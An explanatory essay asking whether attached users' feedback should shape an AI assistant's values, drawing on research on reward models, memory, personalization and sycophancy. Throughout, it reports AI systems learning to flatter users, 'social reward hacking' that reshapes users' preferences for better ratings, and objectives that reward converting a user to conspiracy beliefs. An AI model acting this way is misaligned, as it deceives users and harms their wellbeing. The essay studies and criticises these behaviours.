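# Should individual users' relationships with an AI model shape its values through feedback?

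## What does it mean for users' relationships to shape a model's values?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models, programs that write a reply to whatever a person types. People use them for code and recipes, and also to talk about their own lives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had seen much less use for deeply personal advice a year earlier. Some of these people become attached users, meaning they have an emotional bond with a model or persona and would feel its loss or change. They react to what the model writes with a thumbs up, a heart, or by coming back the next day. Companies use such signals, known as user feedback, to adjust their models. This practice raises the question of whether users' relationships with a model should shape its values, the stable dispositions that determine what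 it favours when aims such as comfort and candour conflict.

Nadia, an invented user, talks to an assistant every night about her partner of six years, who has left her. Most nights she asks it to confirm that he was wholly to blame. She gives the reply a thumbs up when it agrees, but closes the app without rating it when it offers sympathy and adds that it has heard only one side. She is not lying, and nobody else is in the conversation to give a different account.

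### How an assistant acquires its dispositions

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each error, the developer adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The pretrained network can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It next goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

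Nobody can write an ideal answer to every message, so the following step works from judgments. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used the standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, on Meta's social chatbots:

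P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. The formula does not record whether people chose a reply because it was accurate, because it was kind, or because it agreed with them. All of these reasons are combined in a single score.

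The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually penalise drift from the starting model, and they combine several rewards. OpenAI's signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the company says their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in a Meta model, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for a reward that predicts heart reactions. A higher weight on that reward pushes the model harder toward whatever earns hearts.

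Nadia's thumbs up does not fit the comparison formula, because she saw only one reply. Han and colleagues avoided comparisons by training a classifier on a million single replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains the assistant directly on replies with a thumbs up or down and needs no pairs.

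### Four routes from one user to the model

Her relationship with the assistant can have an effect by four routes, which differ a good deal in how far they reach.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Change to weights | Speed | Who can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Nadia | None | Her next conversation | Nadia |
| Her own reward model or adapter | Nadia | None to the shared weights; an adapter adds private ones | After about ten answers, or as feedback arrives | Whoever controls the private part |
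| Pooled ratings | Every user | Yes | Hours to months | The company, by restoring an old version |
| Release tests | Every user | None from the test, which picks between finished versions | About a week | The company, in the same way |

Memory changes only what the model reads. The system stores notes about Nadia and adds relevant ones to the model's input when she writes again, so the same weights produce a different reply. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can come from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. She doesn't have to ask for any of this. Since April 2025, a background process has condensed each user's chats into a summary that it keeps updating, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a stronger version from June 2026. After a month of nightly talks, Nadia's summary might well present her former partner's guilt as fact. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and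 colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that putting a user profile directly before a question makes models more likely to agree when they should not. Nadia can correct the summary, delete items or switch memory off. But deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

A company could also fit something to Nadia alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built personal reward models out of shared parts. They learned a set of base reward functions φ from many people's choices, and wrote the reward of user i for reply y to message x as a weighted sum:

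r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Only the λs are specific to the user, and ten to twenty comparisons are enough to estimate them. The system then steers each reply toward a high score for that user without changing the model's weights. In human evaluations, its replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. If one of the base functions happened to measure how reassuring a reply is, Nadia's choices would give it a large λ. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a simpler use of such a score, in which the shared model writes several candidates and the system sends the one that scores best for the user.

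An adapter goes further, since it adds trainable parameters to the frozen shared model. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compare a private adapter with 4.19 million parameters per user to their own method, which tunes eight. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses about 32,000 and can update them as new feedback comes in. Deleting the private parameters restores the shared model. The eight-parameter method did well at classifying texts, predicting ratings and writing in a user's style. Those tasks do not test a choice between comforting someone and correcting her, so it is unclear how much of a value eight parameters could encode.

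A user's thumbs up has a much wider effect once a company pools it with everyone else's. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a reply, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, de-links it from the user's ID before use, and may train on it. OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off.

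One rating among millions has almost no effect, but ratings are not spread evenly across conversations. Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages, clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding. They then raised the share of hearted replies in their training data to 10% so that the classifier had enough examples to learn from. Conversations like Nadia's probably make up a larger share of such data than of overall traffic.

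Pooling also assumes that what one user wants is right for the next. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a model decide which of them should apply to everyone who asks the same thing. Only 47.9% qualified. The remainder resembled the case of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, which is useful to remember about that person and a bad lesson for a model that serves everyone. (A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of the model's decisions.)

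The pace of pooled training varies widely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor turns users' responses into new weights and ships them as often as every five hours, after checking for regressions. Companies can also reverse an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when it took around 24 hours to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Nadia can't withdraw her own contribution this way, because deleting a record does not remove its effect from weights already trained on it.

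The fourth route requires no training on Nadia's data. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of a group on the old one. Meta's tests ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. One measure, engagement breadth, records whether each user was active in each period, then averages that over the week and across the group. If the periods are days, Nadia, who is active every day, scores 1.0, and someone active on two days scores 0.29. If a new version helped Nadia get over her breakup by Wednesday and she stopped using it, her score would fall. Companies can also compare versions before any user sees the new one. Over ten versions, the average heart prediction on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts, and Han and colleagues propose using it, alongside other checks, to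 block releases.

### Raters and users

A rater is someone a developer asks to compare or score answers for training, and is usually not the person the answers were for. One widely used dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, came from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. A rater follows instructions, often sees two replies side by side, and doesn't have to live with the results of the advice, whereas Nadia, late at night, sees one reply about herself.

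Companies still have several reasons to want Nadia's verdict. Williams and colleagues note that it is free, suits companies that want satisfied customers, and may help tailor replies to the individual. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators may not share the goals of the people who use the product. Nadia also knows things that an outsider does not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, then looked at real conversations in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for one model and 54% for another. The judge was a language model, so the figures do not transfer directly to paid raters, but a stranger reading Nadia's chat also lacks information that she has.

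However, Williams and colleagues list ways users' ratings mislead: people like validation, they rate a reply before its slower effects appear, and they cannot see everything the assistant did. Using paid raters doesn't necessarily solve this. Meta's annotators ranked the chatbots' replies by how engaging they were, so a rater who followed instructions could also have rewarded the reply that Nadia wanted.

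### Tone, values and sycophancy

If months of feedback do change how the assistant talks to Nadia, they may change only its tone. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) separately score whether a model's judgments follow the evidence and whether it accurately acknowledges the person's feelings. Their running example is similar to Nadia's. A team lead is angry with a colleague who missed a deadline, suspects that it was deliberate, and wants help with a complaint. A model can recognise the anger and still point out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. It can also judge the intent correctly but ignore the anger, or respond kindly to the anger but endorse the accusation.

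If Nadia asks a model to judge her former partner, a warm refusal and a curt one differ only in tone. The model's values have shifted when its judgment changes only because she wants it to. If she pastes in messages in which he admits to a year of lying, a harsher judgment of him is a proper response to evidence. If she writes only that she needs someone on her side tonight, and the model then judges him more harshly, it has put comforting her ahead of being honest with her.

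Training does not cleanly separate the two. Han and colleagues report that the most visible effect of optimising for hearts was a more positive and bubbly tone, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warm could lower their accuracy and make them more sycophantic. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that text in the prompt can guide surface behaviour but does not easily reshape the underlying reasoning, whereas training has a deeper effect. On that view, memory mostly changes how the model applies one set of values with Nadia, while pooled training can change the values themselves. Nadia might not notice the difference, because if her stored notes tip the assistant toward comfort every night, the assistant she knows has different priorities from her neighbour's.

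The failure at issue is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests warrant a different response. *Sycophantic Praise* distinguishes adopting a user's position from rating the position or its author too highly, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours. An assistant could therefore stop wrongly agreeing with Nadia but still praise her too much.

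Agreeing with a true claim isn't a mistake, so any measurement has to start with the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims under seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested, and unverifiable, which covers personal experience that no outsider can establish. They rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and count inappropriate agreement when a reply doesn't challenge a claim that warrants correction. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 replies. Nadia's case is hard to fit into this scheme. Her claim that she feels betrayed is unverifiable and needs no correction. Her claim that he was wholly to blame is partly her report and partly a verdict on someone absent, and a model that has heard one side has no grounds to endorse it. The measure also scores one reply at a time, so it would miss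 a harm that builds over months, such as Nadia gradually seeing less of her friends.

Studies need to test whether feedback from people like Nadia, by any of these routes, moves a model toward flattering them or toward caring for them. The tests should use cases where comfort and candour conflict, because in all other cases a flatterer and a good adviser give much the same reply. They also need a measure of how Nadia is doing that doesn't come from her own ratings, because training on those ratings raises her approval whether the model has learned to help her or only to please her.

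## Why let close users teach a model, and how does care differ from flattery?

A reward model has to learn from someone's judgments, and there are good reasons to include Nadia's. If the assistant suggests that she write to her former partner, she, unlike a rater, will know by the end of the week whether he answered and whether she slept worse afterwards. She also knows which friend would pick up the phone at midnight. And she may recognize that a reply that looks tactful to a stranger repeats something her former partner used to say to her.

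But the thumbs up Nadia gives tonight can't reflect what she learns on Friday. Her closeness to the assistant may also weaken her judgment of it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people accepted advice more readily from those they felt emotionally connected to. If that carries over to AI, Nadia is least inclined to question the assistant's replies in the conversations she knows most about. And a reward model may fail to capture what users do know. The heart predictor that Han and colleagues trained at Meta was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

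### Whose taste does a model learn?

Another argument for letting users teach a model is that a small group of raters has usually done so instead. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers typically relied on fewer than 100 people, mostly in the United States, who followed the developer's guidelines on what a good answer was. In one early dataset five contractors produced half of the comparisons, and in another about 20 workers produced 80%. Models trained this way already fit the preferences of particular people, whom few users could identify.

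The ratings a model receives depend measurably on who gives them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-rated model continued the conversation. Participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100), but their views on the importance of value alignment varied widely around an average of 54. People who opened with nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which answers they liked. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and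 another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

The PRISM team then simulated letting a small panel pick one model for everyone. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than a representative panel's choices did. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the US population as a whole but left non-white participants worse off. No model was the favourite of a majority either. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the answers on screen, compared with 25% for a random pick among four.

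This is strong evidence against letting a narrow group decide, but weaker evidence for learning from attached users. The PRISM participants were themselves paid raters, at £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, so a company could respond to the findings by hiring a broader panel. Nobody in the study had time to form a bond with a model. The study also measures "welfare" by how highly people rated a model or how often they chose it, and in Nadia's case it is unclear whether such approval tracks her good. Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences can conflict with self-interest, and give the example of participants who want humanlike models despite evidence of harm. In their data, answers with phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower.

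If users have no say, the company decides by its own taste how warm an assistant should be with a user at midnight. Han and colleagues note that researchers define most reward signals, whereas users define the one based on hearts. That seems half true, because Meta's researchers chose hearts from several candidate signals. They wrote that such choices often begin with "vibes", and they checked the candidates against whether people came back.

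Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Users gave the hearts, but Meta chose to count them and decided how much weight they would carry.

If people differ this much, a developer could stop looking for one model that suits everybody. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe a model whose next word depends on both the user and the preceding text. If Nadia's family regards separation as shameful, such a model could take that into account without assuming the same of her neighbour's. But the benefits and risks have common sources. A more useful assistant is easier to depend on, and a more empathetic one may draw out sensitive disclosures or an unhealthy attachment. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues expressly do not assume that people would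 endorse the result on reflection. Fitting a model to Nadia alone keeps her preferences from affecting other users, but it also means that their preferences no longer moderate how the model responds to her.

The 2023 paper proposed three tiers: governments set limits that nobody can alter, providers add their own, and users adjust the model within both. To set its limits sensibly, a provider needs some idea of what serving Nadia well would mean.

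### What care would be

Around the end of the first century, the Greek essayist Plutarch explained how to tell a flatterer from a friend in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*. Both give pleasure, just as a perfume and a medicine can both smell sweet, but the perfume has no other purpose. Plutarch held that a friend sides with the part of a person that reasons and loves the truth, while a flatterer works on the emotional part and tries to detach it from reason. He thought true frankness addressed errors a person was actually making, and that the pain it caused was healing.

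Plutarch's division between reason and emotion is too sharp to fit Nadia's case. Her grief isn't an error, and on some nights comforting her is the sensible thing to do. A friend in Plutarch's sense could comfort her and still decline to judge a man who isn't there.

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a friend wishes another person good for that person's own sake, while someone who wants others to prosper because he hopes to gain from them has goodwill towards himself. He also distinguishes two kinds of excessively pleasant people: the obsequious person, who has no further motive, and the flatterer, who wants money or what it buys. A model trained on hearts looks more like the obsequious person, since the company that trains it, not the model, gains from Nadia's subscription. That gain alone doesn't condemn the company, because therapists also charge for their time. It matters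 what the company does when her good conflicts with its revenue, for instance when she would be better off ringing a friend than opening the app.

Aristotle also gives a reason to doubt her as a teacher. In the chapter *Of loving and being loved*, he says most people would rather be loved than love, and so are fond of flatterers.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall, in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), defined a person's good as what anyone who cares about her should want for her, for her own sake. By this definition, Nadia's welfare can differ from what she wants tonight, and also from what she values, since she might knowingly give up her own comfort to look after a sister. An evaluator who uses the definition knows which standpoint to take but still has to work out the answer, and two friends who both care about Nadia can disagree about whether she should write to him.

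### When the relationship changes the judge

Asking Nadia what she wants is complicated because her wants can change. In their 2025 paper, Kirk and colleagues argue that a sustained relationship with an AI changes both what a person prefers and how she perceives the system she is rating. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for fitting an AI to a person's goals while allowing for this mutual influence. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", which can happen without anyone intending it. The AI uses social cues to shape someone's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer chats, but harm her long-term wellbeing.

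Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematics. Let s_t be the situation at step t, a_t what the AI does, and θ the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the score she would give in that state. An AI could then maximise any of these totals over H steps:

Earlier self: Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

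Present self: Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Later self: Σ R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The formulas differ only in the subscript on θ, but they can lead an AI to behave in opposite ways. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now scores this at −100, and Bob the believer scores it at +100. If Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step, three steps of conspiracy content total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the AI is rewarded for converting him. If his later self scores every step, the AI is rewarded even sooner.

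Letting the earlier self decide protects Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a believer, then under that rule the AI should keep him one. A therapy chatbot built on the initial preferences of another character, Charlie, may go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts he would otherwise have come to question. An AI that defers to the earlier self can also still influence people. Derek longs to be a poet, so an AI serving that wish pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

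Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each present self, for its own moment | Rewards making a person easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self, for everything | Permits any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | The first self, for everything | Can lock in old preferences |
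| Natural shifts | The selves she would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Present selves, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The present self, one step ahead | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One self that somebody designates as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
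| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every self she could become, each compared with having no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

They liken standard training on human ratings to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Looking further ahead can expose the delayed harm of clickbait, but it does not fix the problem, because it also gives the AI time to influence people in slower ways.

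Suppose Nadia told the model on the first night that she wanted to get through her breakup without turning bitter. After two months of the model agreeing with her, she is bitter, certain and grateful, and she rates every reply highly. Her earlier self seems the better judge. If she had instead begun by wanting revenge and gradually let it go, most people would trust her later self. The two cases can have the same mathematical structure, and Carroll and colleagues accept that the structure alone may not identify the right objective. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

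### Four tests

As no one version of Nadia can settle the matter, evidence has to come from several kinds of observation. These accounts of care suggest four tests:

- **Soundness:** does the model's agreement depend on whether the claim is sound?
- **Hindsight:** does the user's approval survive once she knows how things turned out?
- **Welfare:** does she fare better than she would have done otherwise?
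- **Disapproval:** will the model give a reply she will dislike when her interests call for it?

Researchers can test soundness by holding the facts fixed and changing what the user hopes to hear, then doing the reverse. They could also have Nadia's former partner tell the story. If the model assures each of them that the other was wholly to blame, at least one of those assurances is wrong. The test works poorly on claims of Nadia's that can't be verified. It also misses selective truth, since an assistant could confirm only the accurate parts of her complaint every night and still leave her with a false picture.

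The hindsight test means asking Nadia again weeks later, preferably after some time away from the assistant, because first impressions fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of several versions of a model every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated versions that sought a relationship, through simulated emotion and self-disclosure for example, 11 points more engaging than colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But Bob the believer would pass this test, because he approves in hindsight of what converted him. The test may also count good advice as bad, since someone may resent it for years.

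To measure welfare, researchers could track Nadia's sleep, her loneliness and how often she sees friends. They also need a comparison group, since most people recover from a breakup to some extent whatever their assistant does. The same trial shows why researchers can't use approval as a measure of welfare. Relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, yet Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. Even if the average effect is negligible, the assistant might help or harm someone like Nadia a good deal. Better outcomes also don't prove that the assistant treated her honestly. If it falsely told her that her ex had moved abroad, she might recover faster, but the assistant would fail the soundness test.

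The disapproval test is closest to what the old texts describe. Aristotle's friendly person will inflict small pains for the sake of a great future pleasure, while Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, on the appeal of something "always there for you, that never criticises you". Researchers can pick conversations in which they expect an honest reply to lose Nadia's thumbs up, count how often the model still replies honestly, and repeat the count after further training on user ratings. They should include cases where the helpful reply is to tell her to close the app and call someone.

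A model could pass by being harsh, so this result means little unless the model also passes on soundness. Flatterers have long scolded people over trifles to make their praise more believable. A model might also accept Nadia's disapproval only because another judge rewarded its candour during training. That would still be better for her than flattery, but the candour might not last if the judge changed.

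None of the four tests requires a model to feel anything. Aristotle would not have called the result friendship. He thought people could not be friends with lifeless objects, because the love is not mutual and it would be ridiculous to wish wine well. If a model has no wishes, it lacks even one-sided goodwill. It can still have a stable disposition to answer as a caring person would, just as a doctor who feels nothing for a patient can give the right treatment. Kirk and colleagues consider it largely irrelevant whether the AI "feels" that it is in a relationship, since the user's perception gives the relationship its significance.

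Feelings matter more if Nadia believes the model has them. She may forgive a blunt reply or follow a bad suggestion because she thinks it comes from someone who loves her. If she asks the model whether it cares about her, the soundness test also applies to its answer.

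## Do people who rate answers prefer flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people enjoy agreement. Raters pick replies that side with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the model more agreeable. If so, raters should favour agreeable replies even when the user is wrong. But if they favour agreement mainly when the user is right, the model learns something closer to good judgment from their choices, and the flattery must come largely from another source.

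### The first analysis of raters' choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies from the part of the dataset about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from those features:

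P(A beats B) = σ(α_1 φ_1 + … + α_23 φ_23)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have it equally. Each α measures how much that feature affects raters' choices when the other features are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, so even the strongest would turn an even contest into roughly 56 to 44, a real but small bias. Between replies that GPT-4 rated equally truthful, the one closer to the user's view tended to win, but the analysis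 doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts at a convincing defence of the error. They compared it with either a bare correction or a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. This often-quoted figure compares a polished argument with a curt denial, and a reward model that favours explanation would also choose the argument. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, though the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 itself found most plausible.

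Human crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so they had no pride at stake. They seem to have erred more because they couldn't tell which of two confident replies was true than because they enjoyed flattery.

### Agreement with claims that deserve it

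Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta directly tested whether raters favour agreement when the user is wrong. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user had made at least one claim. Their automated grader assessed the user's claims and then scored the replies. For each pair of replies, they checked whether the preferred one was more agreeable than the other, equally agreeable or less agreeable. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

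| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

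Raters lean slightly toward agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The same lean appeared in all three datasets when two other models did the grading.

Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims. When the claim was factual and valid, the gap in favor of agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Raters also had good reason to dislike some of the replies that disagreed. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the losing reply challenged a valid claim, while in 2.2% only the winning reply did. Winning replies did worse than losing ones on inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

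The datasets disagree sharply about claims like Nadia's, which these averages don't show. The moral and interpersonal category covers judgments of other people, including one-sided descriptions of someone who isn't there. One of the paper's examples is a tenant who wants to use several fake accounts to wreck a negligent landlord's ratings.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
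| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, from a user closed to disagreement | +5.6 | +17.2 | −1.4 |

When a user on Chatbot Arena made an invalid moral claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points, larger than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment the gap was −2.3 points. Some of these figures may come from little more than 100 comparisons, the paper's cut-off. At that size chance alone could move a gap by around 14 points, so the Community Alignment result is best read as no clear preference either way. The Chatbot Arena gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

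Raters don't prefer flattery in general, since they don't favour agreement with invalid claims in every dataset. But a narrower worry remains, and it covers the conversations where an attached user most needs candour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree even when a claim is invalid. They did not train a model on these datasets, so they don't know how often this happens.

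Grading adds some uncertainty, because when different models rated which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were level, their ratings matched only 54% to 61% of the time. This matters less for an average over thousands of pairs than for the narrow subsets. The authors also say their method does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values where no reference answer exists.

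*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a reply protects the user's self-image, which can be judged even when a question has no correct answer. In 1,404 requests for personal advice drawn from preference datasets, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This suggests raters rewarded a gentle manner more than agreement on substance, although a validating tone can imply agreement that the reply never states.

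### Who rates, and under what instructions

People on Chatbot Arena type whatever they like and vote for the better of two models' replies. Nobody asks them to consider whether a reply is fair to someone outside the conversation, such as a landlord. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined being the user. Community Alignment annotators took part in a project about values and chose among four replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may have led them to judge more deliberately. If so, the same person might choose a flattering reply on Chatbot Arena but reject it in a study about values.

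This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the datasets differ in nearly every other way. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem defensive or seem to want validation, and it contains more invalid claims than HH-RLHF. About 92% of HH-RLHF examples include a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has far more content about how people see themselves. In seven in ten Community Alignment pairs, the two candidate replies were equally agreeable, so annotators there had fewer chances to show a preference.

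Nationality and language probably don't explain the whole difference. In the English part of Community Alignment, the overall gap was only +0.7. Its American annotators more often preferred replies that were less agreeable about contested self-perceptions, with a gap of −14.2 points.

The effect of higher stakes also differed between datasets. The preference for agreement was stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but weaker in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). If instructions or role cause these differences, a company has some control over them. A thumbs-up button in a chat app comes with no instructions, so it is more like Chatbot Arena than like either of the other datasets.

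### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

Raters may also be blamed for habits that models pick up earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, testing the copies that developers had released after each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

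After supervised fine-tuning alone, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the advice test, the closest to Nadia's case, supervised fine-tuning raised the three models' scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. Preference training then changed them by −2.4, +4.0 and −0.8 points.

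Sharma and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They added that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, and the one used had not. Raters may not have created the habit, but their choices seem to have been too weak or too mixed to correct it. The models Yang and colleagues tested are also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and their results do not show what heavier training on ratings from attached users would do.

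### When the conflict is the rater's own

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half to one that disapproved. Afterwards they rated the model and said how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

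In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a conflict whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply on scales from 1 to 7.

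| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people rated the sycophantic model about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to it, but 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

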